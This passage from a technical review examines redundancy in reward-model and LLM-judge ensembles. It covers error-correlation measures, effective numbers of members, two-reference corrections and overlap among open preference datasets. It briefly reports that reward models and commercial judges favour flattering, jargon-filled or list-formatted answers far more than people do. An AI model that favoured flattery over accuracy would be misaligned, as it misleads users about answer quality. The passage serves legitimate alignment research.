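
Separate members clearly helped on ConvAbuse and hurt on MD-Agreement, where the average annotator had labelled only about 49 training texts. The differences on ArMIS and HS-Brexit are not much larger than the variation between training runs. Cui and colleagues attribute the ArMIS result to the dataset having only three annotators, which limits how varied the members can be. A lack of labels is an unlikely cause, because each ArMIS annotator had labelled nearly as many texts as each HS-Brexit annotator.

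The benefit also depends on the measure. The ensembles with one member per annotator did worse on all four datasets when measured by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

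## How can redundancy among members be detected?

Ensemble members are redundant if they make the same mistakes. A developer cannot identify those mistakes from the members' scores alone, and so needs response pairs with trusted labels from outside the ensemble and its training data. These could be answers to maths problems that a program can check, or responses that many careful annotators have compared.

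### From trusted labels to an effective number

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured redundancy among judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare texts. For an ensemble of J reward models, the same procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect several hundred comparisons with trusted labels. Some should involve responses from the policy that the ensemble will help to train, because errors on those responses do the most damage.
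2. For each member, write down a 1 for every pair it ranks wrongly and a 0 for every pair it ranks correctly.
3. For every two members, calculate the correlation between their lists of ones and zeros, φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). Here p₁ and p₂ are the members' error rates, and p₁₂ is the share of pairs that both rank wrongly.
4. Put the average correlation φ̄ into the formula for the effective number of members, J / (1 + (J − 1)φ̄). Statisticians know it as the Kish formula, after the survey researcher Leslie Kish.
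5. Arrange the correlations in a J × J matrix, find its largest eigenvalue λ, and calculate J/λ as a second estimate. The eigenvalue is 1 if no errors are correlated and J if all members make identical errors.
6. Repeat step 4 for every possible subset of two members, three members and so on, and plot the average and the range for each size.
7. Sort the comparisons into groups of similar difficulty. Within each group, shuffle each member's ones and zeros separately, then recalculate φ̄. Do this thousands of times and compare the results with the real φ̄.

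The eigenvalue estimate cannot exceed the Kish estimate. If it is much lower, some members are far more alike than others, which the average correlation does not show.

Shuffling leaves each member's error rate in each group unchanged, so members still do worse on hard pairs, but within a group their errors now coincide only by chance. If the real φ̄ is higher than almost all the shuffled values, the members share particular mistakes. The effective number should include the correlation due to difficulty, because that correlation limits the benefit of averaging as much as any other.

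Recording only whether each member is right or wrong can make an ensemble look less redundant than it is, because these outcomes can be much less correlated than the hidden variables behind them, as in Chen's pool of 67 models. The effective number of members in an ensemble that averages scores may therefore be lower than this procedure indicates.

### A small example

Suppose three reward models rank 20 pairs, and each gets five wrong.

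| Member | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 |

Suppose three reward models, A, B and C, each make 5 mistakes on the same 20 preference comparisons. If their errors were independent, two members would share 1.25 mistakes on average. A and B share four, so their error correlation is (0.20 − 0.0625)/0.1875 = 0.73. C shares two mistakes with each of them, which gives a correlation of 0.20 for both pairs. The average of the three correlations is 0.38, and the Kish formula gives an effective number of 1.71 members. Dividing the three members by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, 1.83, gives a similar estimate of 1.64.

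Comparing the effective number of members across subsets shows which members are redundant. The effective number is 1.15 for A and B together and 1.67 for A and C. Adding B to A and C raises it only to 1.71.

Suppose that pairs 1 to 10 are hard and the rest are easy. All the mistakes are then in the hard group, and after shuffling, two members still share 2.5 mistakes on average. The average correlation would be 0.33, slightly below the actual 0.38, so difficulty alone could explain most of it. The four mistakes that A and B share look more suspicious, but two members would share at least four in about 10% of shuffles. Twenty pairs are too few to tell whether difficulty explains the shared mistakes. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 to 300 items.

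### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli's panel had two judges from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each judge labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences from the ChaosNLI dataset according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In that dataset, 100 people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

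The nine judges had error rates from 28% to 36%, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, they provide 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31), and the eigenvalue method gives a similar figure of 2.16. The interval accounts for variation in the sample of items but not in the choice of judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas judges with independent errors would be expected to all be wrong on less than one.

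Subsets of five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and adding the other four judges raised this by only 0.22. The best subset of five was worth 2.17 votes, almost as much as the full panel. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth 2.56 votes. The averages fit the Kish formula closely, but this does not independently confirm the formula, because Kohli used it to calculate the value of each subset.

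For the shuffling test, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached 0.39. The judges therefore shared many more mistakes than these groups explain. But items within a group can still differ in difficulty, and some may be hard for language models but not for people.

To measure how much the correlation hurt the majority vote, Kohli simulated judges that vote independently. Each one made the same kinds of errors as its real counterpart, at the same rates for each correct label and difficulty group. The table compares the real panel's majority vote with this simulation. SNLI is a second dataset for the same task. In AlphaNLI, judges pick the better of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, a test for reward models, they pick the better of two responses.

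| Test | Effective votes | Real panel | Simulated independent panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On the main test, the real panel fell 22 percentage points short of the independent one. The best single judge nearly matched the real panel on that test and beat it on the other three, but a developer would need trusted labels to know which judge is best.

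A higher effective number does not guarantee a more accurate panel. In the main test, removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel lowered the effective number by 0.04 but raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Accuracy improved after six of the nine possible removals. A developer should therefore plot the ensemble's accuracy for each subset next to its effective number.

Which company made a judge was a poor guide to whether it was redundant. Judges from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for those from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's and Google's models. Keeping only the best judge from each company gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for all subsets of seven. Different instructions and more random sampling changed almost nothing, while asking the judges to reason step by step raised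 the average correlation to 0.46.

### Are people less redundant?

Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes among human annotators at 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. This suggests that the judges are considerably more redundant than human annotators, but the comparison has two weaknesses.

No fixed group of people labelled all the items in this calculation. Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the 100 available, as if the annotators were interchangeable. A fixed group of ten annotators who had the same training or followed the same guidelines could share more mistakes.

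The calculation also treats the human majority's answer as correct. If most annotators share a misconception, a judge that avoids it is marked wrong. The calculation therefore largely misses errors that the annotators share, and it counts every difference from the human majority that the judges have in common as a shared error.

Disputed items account for some of the judges' apparent mistakes. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the supposedly correct label. But when Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67.

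### Twenty-one configurations of seven models

In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), the judges read product descriptions and decided whether the text supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish. They could also answer that the text gave no information. Seven models from different companies each used three prompts, for a total of 21 judge configurations, and each configuration judged 12,726 products.

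The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between configurations of the same model and 0.34 between configurations of different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat every individual judge, with the full panel reaching 95.2% against 92.1% for the best single-judge configuration. Even 2.6 effective votes can therefore improve on one judge. However, Scarinci and colleagues chose the correct labels in a way that favoured the panel. Each product came with a label from the program that had generated the data. The researchers accepted this label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert decided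 the rest.

A mistake that both the panel and the generating program made could therefore count as correct. This would make the error correlation look too low and the panel too accurate. To check, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12. None of the 12 came from the 100 cases in which all 21 configurations had agreed. Errors shared by every configuration were evidently uncommon, but finding none in 100 cases is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

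### Correlated scores or correlated errors?

A high correlation between members' scores can mean that they share errors or that they are all good. For example, two perfect reward models would agree on the score of every response, so their scores would have a correlation of 1.

In the simplest case, let true quality vary across responses with variance s², and let each member's error have variance σ² and be unrelated to quality. If the members' errors have correlation ρ, their scores have the correlation

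(s² + ρσ²) / (s² + σ²).

Even when members' errors are independent (ρ = 0), their scores correlate at 0.5 if quality and error have equal variance, and at 0.8 if quality has four times the variance of error. If errors don't depend on quality, the score correlation is never below ρ, so a low score correlation indicates that members share little error. It is weaker evidence if errors do depend on quality, for example if all members underrate the best responses. The rank correlations between members that Halpern and colleagues reported are also based on scores, so they don't measure shared error either.

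*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports correlations among judges that graded responses from three preference datasets, averaging 0.71 on UltraFeedback and 0.49 on both HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3. Using the limit 1/ρ, the paper concludes that any number of similar judges would be worth at most about 1.4 independent judges on UltraFeedback and 2.0 on the other two.

But these are correlations between raw scores. Judges with independent errors would also have a correlation of 0.49 if response quality varied about as much as their errors, and 0.71 if the variance of quality was about 2.4 times that of error. A wider range of response quality in UltraFeedback could therefore explain the higher correlation on that dataset. The researchers attribute it to GPT-4 having written the dataset's reference labels, but those labels aren't used to calculate the correlation between two judges'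 scores.

Acharya and colleagues also calculated something closer to an error correlation. They recorded whether each judge's grades for a response were within a certain distance of the reference grades, then correlated these yes-or-no results for 13 judges. They repeated this with three different distances.

| Dataset | Score correlation | Correlation in closeness to the reference |
|---|---|---|
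| UltraFeedback | 0.71 | 0.45–0.53 |
| HelpSteer 2 | 0.49 | 0.47–0.53 |

The gap between the datasets almost disappears, with three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones on both. However, the measure ignores the direction of an error. If one judge grades a response far too high and another far too low, both count as failing together, although their errors would cancel in an average. The researchers published no such figures for HelpSteer 3, where they used only 100 samples.

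### From prompted judges to trained reward models

The procedure works for reward models as well as judges, but the numbers may not carry over. Most of the judges in these studies came from different companies and started from different pretrained models, while many reward-model ensembles share both a base model and a preference dataset, so an ensemble of reward models could easily be more redundant than Kohli's panel.

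Judges that compare two responses can share a bias towards one position. On RewardBench, all nine of Kohli's judges were biased towards the response labelled A, despite an instruction to ignore the order. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot have this bias. The difference between its scores also shows how much better one response seems, which a simple vote discards.

None of the judge studies trained the judges on a preference dataset and then changed that dataset, so they show that very different language models still share errors, but not how many more they would share if trained on redundant preference data. For trained reward models, the most direct estimate is still Afrin and Shihab's figure of about 1.5 effective members from an ensemble of four.

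### Why disagreement is a poor guide

The spread of members' scores can be measured without expensive trusted labels, but a wide spread does not necessarily indicate useful variety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports wide spreads among the ten reward heads mentioned earlier, which scored preferred responses from four parts of RewardBench. For a single response, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4 in every part. A variance of 4 means that scores typically differ from their average by about two points.

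The gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores also varied from head to head, so the heads did not differ merely by a constant. They could still have ranked responses similarly, since one head may use a wider scale than another. The heads may also have stayed close to their random starting weights, because the learning rate was only 0.00001 and training lasted about 2,000 steps. The researchers did not measure the correlation between the heads' errors, so the spread does not establish that averaging them helped.

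In the earlier notation, each score is q + b + eⱼ, where b is the shared error. Because q and b are the same for all members, the variance among the members' scores depends only on the member-specific errors eⱼ. If these have a variance of 4, averaging ten members leaves an error variance of 0.4 plus the variance of b. The total is 0.4 if there is no shared error and 4.4 if the shared error also has a variance of 4, but the variance among the members' scores is the same in both cases.

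Disagreement can still help detect errors specific to individual members. When Kohli's judges all gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, against 63.1% when at least one differed. But they were still wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. A filter that removed disputed items would have kept all those unanimous mistakes. Afrin and Shihab note that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that a reward-model ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

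### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can measure shared error without further assumptions. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add it to the true quality of every response and subtract it from every member's error. Since

rⱼ = q + errorⱼ = (q + h) + (errorⱼ − h),

the scores stay exactly as they were. So does everything that can be calculated from them, including the spread and the correlations between members. But the ensemble's error has changed by −h, and h could be anything.

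Suppose every member scores a wordy answer 3 and a concise answer 1. If those scores match the answers' true quality, every member is correct. If the concise answer deserves 3 and the wordy one 1, every member overrates the wordy answer by two points and underrates the concise one by two. The members' scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the higher-scoring answer is actually better, and adding a thousand members that give the same scores would not help.

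A developer can get around this result either by assuming that shared errors follow a certain pattern, in which case the conclusions depend on that assumption, or by comparing the scores with an outside reference.

### What one noisy reference does

References also contain errors, and those errors can look like redundancy. Suppose the reference gives q + η, where η is random noise with variance τ² that is unrelated to the members' errors. Subtracting the reference from member j's score leaves errorⱼ − η. The same η now appears in every member's measured error, so it adds τ² to every variance and every covariance. If the true error correlation is ρ, the measured one is

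(ρσ² + τ²) / (σ² + τ²).

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and τ² = 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.47, so four members that are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones appear equivalent to 1.7. The spread of the members' scores does not reveal this discrepancy, because η cancels when one measured error is subtracted from another.

Afrin and Shihab used another reward model as the reference, and noise in it may have lowered their estimate of about 1.5 effective members. If that noise made up 30% of the variance in the measured errors for the ensemble with an effective number of 1.56, the true number would be about 2.1.

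Wrong labels have the same effect on lists of ones and zeros. Suppose nine members each rank 90% of pairs correctly and make independent errors, but 5% of the test labels are wrong. On a mislabelled pair, every member that ranks the responses correctly is marked wrong. This alone produces a measured correlation of 0.25 and reduces the apparent number of independent members from nine to three. The problem is worst for accurate members, because wrong labels cause a large share of their apparent mistakes. A few wrong labels in RewardBench could therefore explain part of the 0.44 correlation that Kohli measured there.

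### How two references correct it

Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two references with independent errors, η₁ and η₂. To find the covariance between the errors of members j and k, measure member j against one reference and member k against the other:

Cov(errorⱼ − η₁, errorₖ − η₂) = Cov(errorⱼ, errorₖ) − Cov(errorⱼ, η₂) − Cov(η₁, errorₖ) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors, the last three terms are zero, and only the covariance between the two members' errors remains. Setting j = k gives a member's error variance, also measured against both references. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the corrected error correlation.

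Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation of four members with an error correlation of 0.5. The true variance of their average error was 0.625.

| Variance of each reference's noise | Estimate with one reference | Estimate with two references |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The simulated references were independent by design, so the simulation confirms the algebra but does not test real references. If two references share errors with each other, Cov(η₁, η₂) is positive and the members still look too redundant. If the references share errors with the members, the two subtracted terms can hide real redundancy. In the worst case, both references and all members have the same bias, and its variance appears in all four terms and cancels completely. Two more reward models trained on the same preference data would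 therefore be poor references.

Real references can also disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared a reward model based on Llama 3 with one based on Mistral. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining different kinds of reference, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. This is easiest in maths, where the program's results are nearly free of error, and hardest for questions of taste or tone.

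The correction also needs more data if the developer wants a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a reliable upper limit on the ensemble's error variance from 80 maths problems. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the limit useless. They calculate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 response pairs.

### Finding the cause

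Members' errors may be highly correlated because of their preference data or their base model. A developer can find out which by varying the two separately. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing members that differ in fine-tuning seed, pretraining seed or architecture, but they have not run the experiment, and their proposal does not include varying the preference data.

A version that includes them could use two base models, two preference datasets of equal size and two fine-tuning seeds for each combination, giving eight reward models and 28 pairs. Four pairs differ only in seed, eight differ in seed and dataset, eight differ in seed and base model, and eight differ in all three. The developer measures the error correlation for every pair on the same trusted comparisons and averages it within each group. The correlations in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

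| What differs between the two members | Average error correlation | Limit on the effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| Seed and base model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Seed and dataset | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Seed, base model and dataset | 0.45 | 2.2 |

In this example, changing the dataset lowers the correlation by 0.25, and changing the base model lowers it by 0.10. The preference data would therefore be the larger cause of redundancy, and new data would help more than a new base model. Changing both lowers the correlation by 0.35, the sum of the two separate effects, so the developer can treat the two causes as separate. If the effects were not additive, the effect of changing the data would depend on the base model.

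The remaining 0.45 is error that even members with different data and base models share. It could come from habits common to both groups of annotators, from similar pretraining text or from mistakes in the trusted labels. Two references would help rule out mistakes in the labels.

The comparison is fair only if the eight members are about equally accurate. Splitting one dataset in half would give each member less data, so the drop in correlation could come from weaker members making more random errors. Two samples from the same source differ only in which comparisons they contain, so the experiment can't detect the effect of different label biases, as it might with datasets from different annotators. With only two base models and two datasets, the result may be specific to those choices.

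To test the effect of repetition directly, the developer can train two more groups of members on equally large datasets from the same source, one with varied comparisons and the other with many near-copies. Within each group, members differ only in the seed. If repetition makes members redundant, the group trained on near-copies should have the higher error correlation.

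## How much independent signal do open preference datasets contain?

There are dozens of public preference datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of pairs. No published study appears to have measured how much independent signal they contain, but indirect evidence suggests much less than their number and size imply. Many reuse the same material, adding more pairs often improves reward models very little, and a few features of the responses predict many of the labels. However, the datasets are not interchangeable, because each is more useful for some tasks than for others.

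### Datasets built from the same material

A preference dataset can reuse prompts, responses or labels from an older one. If it reuses only the prompts, with responses from new models and labels from new annotators, the two datasets mainly share topics. If it also reuses the responses, they share the range of quality and style that annotators can compare. If it reuses the labels as well, it adds nothing to the original, and a developer who trains one ensemble member on each dataset trains both on the same comparisons.

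*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) traces the origins of five open datasets that developers often use for direct preference optimisation.

| Dataset | Size | Where the material came from |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | Prompts from public collections, including FLAN, Evol-Instruct and TruthfulQA; responses from 17 language models; scores from GPT-4 |
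| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | More than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback and WildChat |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | Several open datasets, many from the company Argilla |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Mostly ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations; scores from human annotators |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Several sources, including Evol-Instruct; the rejected version of each program contains deliberately inserted bugs |

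TuluDPO and UltraFeedback overlapped enough that Djuhera and colleagues removed duplicates before combining them. TuluDPO, the later mixture, therefore reuses material from UltraFeedback, although the overlap alone doesn't show that it also kept GPT-4's original labels. Even the specialised code dataset is not entirely separate, since it and UltraFeedback both draw on Evol-Instruct.

Mixtures that do keep the old labels also keep their faults. GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, which made the choice of the preferred one arbitrary. Every ensemble member trained on such a pair learns the same arbitrary label, even if the pair comes from datasets with different names.

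In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) give counts of repeated prompts. They were studying how reward models respond to labels that express different degrees of certainty, and they needed test pairs with prompts the models had never seen. For the final test, they set aside 24,806 of 148,211 pairs drawn from UltraFeedback, a second version called UltraFeedback-Binarized, HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and two benchmarks. UltraFeedback supplied 11,300 of the test pairs and its second version another 10,842, so 89% came from one project. In some checks, the researchers counted the two versions as a single family.

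They then dropped every test pair whose prompt also appeared elsewhere in the pool, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. Of these pairs, 121 had prompts that appeared in the training set, 904 in the validation set, and 1,252 in an older test set. Some prompts appeared in more than one of these sets, so the total was 2,245 pairs, or 9% of the test pairs. The dropped pairs contained 2,108 of the 14,662 distinct prompts, or 14%.

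These repeats are between parts of one pool, not between named datasets, and they probably understate the overlap because exact matching misses reworded prompts. The training set also accounted for the fewest matches, even though it was by far the largest part of the pool, with 99,926 pairs, presumably because whoever split the pool had already kept most repeated prompts on one side.

The number of pairs can exaggerate the amount of information even without copying. The 24,806 test pairs had only 14,662 different prompts, or about 1.7 pairs per prompt. Suppose GPT-4 scores four responses to one prompt. A developer can form six pairs from them, but only three of the comparisons are independent, because the other three score gaps can be calculated by adding the gaps between neighbouring scores.

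### One family at the top of the leaderboard

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or trained on highly similar data. The shared base, Skywork-Reward, is itself a finished reward model, so models built on it started with its preferences as well as a language model's general knowledge.

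A developer who picked five of those 20 models at random would on average get four from this group. The five might make many of the same mistakes even if they had different makers and loss functions. The finding describes the leaderboard in 2025 and may not hold for newer models.

Changing the loss function did little to improve the Skywork-Reward models that Liu and colleagues compared. The original 27-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 on seven benchmarks, while two variants with different losses, LDL-Reward and QRM-Gemma, averaged 71.0 and 65.0. Both variants scored slightly higher than the original on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues caution that this result may not hold for other models.

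They also tested directly whether two related models correct each other. They used two Skywork-Reward models, one built on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Gemma (27 billion), to choose which labels to keep and which to reverse in a large pool of public preference pairs. People then judged a sample of these decisions.

| Models making the decision | People agreed with keeping the label | People agreed with reversing it |
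|---|---|---|
| Llama version | 69% | 57% |
| Gemma version | 72% | 61% |
| Both together | 71% | 60% |

Using both models was no better than using the Gemma version alone. If their errors had been independent and half of the original labels had been right, the decisions on which both agreed would have matched people's judgement about 85% and 67% of the time. Because the two had different base models, this result is among the clearest signs that models trained on the same open data share their mistakes. It isn't conclusive, since the Qwen and InternVL reward models described earlier also shared their data, and averaging them still improved results on some tests.

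### What more pairs add

If a preference dataset is redundant, a reward model should learn most of what it contains from a fraction of the pairs. Early results were mixed. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated that each doubling of their dataset of summary comparisons, up to about 65,000 pairs, raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. In 2023, Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving at 2.9 million pairs.

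In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Peking University's SafeRLHF, and votes from LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose slightly with every doubling of the training data. SafeRLHF gained the most, at 2.4–4.7% per doubling, and the larger models gained less than the smaller ones.

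On RewardBench, which contains other kinds of prompts, adding more pairs mostly made no difference to scores and sometimes lowered them. Scores depended instead on which dataset the pairs came from. SafeRLHF was best on safety at every size, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone who publishes a preference dataset should report how much the full dataset improves results over the first 10–25%.

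They also reversed some of the labels at random. With 30% reversed, the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Repetition in the data would produce this robustness. At that error rate, a pattern illustrated by a single pair has the wrong label 30% of the time, but if 25 pairs illustrate it, most of them will have the right label about 98% of the time.

These percentages overstate how much the models learned, however, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would reach 71% of that figure. The weakest result, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, would then mean an accuracy of about 55%, barely better than guessing. The best results, around 95%, came from UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena votes and are better evidence that the data are redundant.

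Pairs of responses that hardly differ also carry little information. HH-RLHF contains many more of these pairs than UltraFeedback, perhaps because closely related language models wrote both responses in each HH-RLHF pair. Shen and colleagues trained reward models only on pairs with clearly different responses and compared them with models trained on the same number of random pairs. Selecting pairs this way often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Near-identical responses therefore do not explain why large reward models gain so little from extra data.

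Liu and colleagues repeated the size test on a much larger scale in 2025. They started with 80,000 carefully chosen pairs and added public pairs with their original labels. Over eight rounds, the average benchmark score rose from 70.0 to at most 72.5. When they added another 12 million pairs, the resulting model did not beat the one trained on the first 80,000.

Repetition is only one possible reason for a flat curve. Relabelling the pairs changed the result considerably, so wrong labels were at least part of the problem. The type of question may matter as well. Liu and colleagues report that in WorldPM, another large reward-modelling project, more data kept improving objective judgements but not subjective ones. And in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, returns diminished even though every increase brought new prompts. A flat curve shows that more pairs of the same kind won't help much,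 but it doesn't show that the pairs are copies.

Djuhera and colleagues selected 190,000 of the roughly 440,000 pairs in their five datasets, leaving out duplicates, badly written prompts and pairs whose labels conflicted with a reward model's scores. Llama averaged 56.0 on 14 benchmarks when trained on this selection and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, which has over 80,000 more pairs. Much of the discarded data was evidently unnecessary. But the selection also changed the mix of tasks and the quality of the labels, so the gain does not show how much of the data was redundant.

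FsfairX, a reward model trained on a pool of eight open sources, disagreed with 20–30% of the labels in four of the five datasets. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but others may have recorded preferences that are rare in open data. Filtering out such labels can therefore make a dataset cleaner but also more similar to the others.

### A few features that predict the labels

Two datasets that share no prompts can still train reward models to favor the same features, such as bullet points. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data for preferences toward five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. Two of the models were built on Gemma and two on Llama, and they ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

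For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it had more of the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers checked how often the reward models disagreed with the majority.

The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Adding ensemble members cannot correct worse-than-chance errors. If five members each choose wrongly 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 59% of the time, and adding more members raises that rate.

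The models preferred lists even more strongly, choosing the version with a list in 89.5% of cases on average. Since no model can exceed 100%, each of the four must have preferred lists at least 58% of the time, regardless of its base model. People also tended to prefer the lists, and the disagreement rate was only about 15%, so the models' preference was mostly not an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The second imbalance is small, yet the trained models favoured jargon far more than people did. Training apparently turned small regularities in the data into strong preferences. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12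 for people.

The Skywork data is probably not the only cause. Three commercial language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had some of the same biases, and they chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Their makers do not publish their training data, but all three are unlikely to have got these biases from one open dataset. The study reports averages over the four reward models, so it doesn't show how often those models failed on the same pairs.

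Testing five suspected features does not show how many others there are. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to find features instead of choosing them in advance. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can describe each feature by looking at the examples that activate it.

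The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If no response in the dataset contains a joke, we cannot tell from the labels whether people like jokes, however many pairs there are. If many pairs differ in humour but annotators choose the funnier response half the time, the dataset can measure the preference, but the annotators as a group don't have one. A reward model can learn only from features that vary between responses and also affect which one annotators choose.

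*What's In My Human Feedback?* finds that across seven datasets, a small number of understandable features account for most of the signal that predicts the labels. To see how such a share is calculated, suppose a reward model predicts 70% of the labels correctly and a simple formula based on ten features predicts 64%. Guessing gives 50%, so the formula captures 14 of the 20 percentage points that the reward model gains over guessing, or 70% of the predictable signal.

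This fits the idea that ensemble members trained on such data soon run out of new features to learn. But the remainder may matter more than its size suggests. The correctness of a date or a line of code is hard to express as a general feature, and it can decide which of two equally polished answers is better. The share also leaves out any signal that current reward models cannot predict. If a better base model could recognise more of what annotators responded to, the same ten features would account for less of the signal.

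### Why principal components do not count preferences

Some methods seem to show the opposite, that preference data contain thousands of separate preferences. A decomposed reward model starts from the base model's internal representation of a response, φ(x, y), which is a list of D numbers. For each pair, it takes the difference

d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻).

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, all at right angles to one another. Each direction can serve as a small reward model that scores a response by its position along it. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, D is typically 4,096, so the method can produce 4,096 reward models.

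That number comes from the design of the base model and reveals nothing about people. The directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix

C = (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ,

and every symmetric matrix with D rows has D eigenvectors at right angles to each other. A dataset in which people cared only about length would also produce 4,096 directions.

The directions do not depend on which response people preferred. Reversing a label turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, but (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ equals dᵢdᵢᵀ, so C stays the same. Random labels would therefore give the same directions. Some versions of PCA first subtract the average difference from every dᵢ, in which case the labels affect the directions, but only through that average.

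Keeping only the directions with the most variation doesn't solve the problem, because responses can vary a lot in ways nobody cares about, such as topic. PCA can also split one preference across several directions. For example, if people like short, casual answers, PCA might find one direction for length and another for formality.

PCA can still help a developer who has some labels from a particular user work out which combination of directions fits that user's taste. But to count preferences, the developer would have to add directions one at a time, check how much each improves predictions on new pairs, and count the ones that help.

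### Where the datasets differ

Open datasets are good for different things, which is the strongest evidence against treating them as copies of each other. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same Llama model on each of their five datasets with identical settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks each resulting model solved.

| Training data | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (ARC) |
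|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | 79.5 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ORPO mix | 82.0 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 71.6 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.4 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 45.1 |

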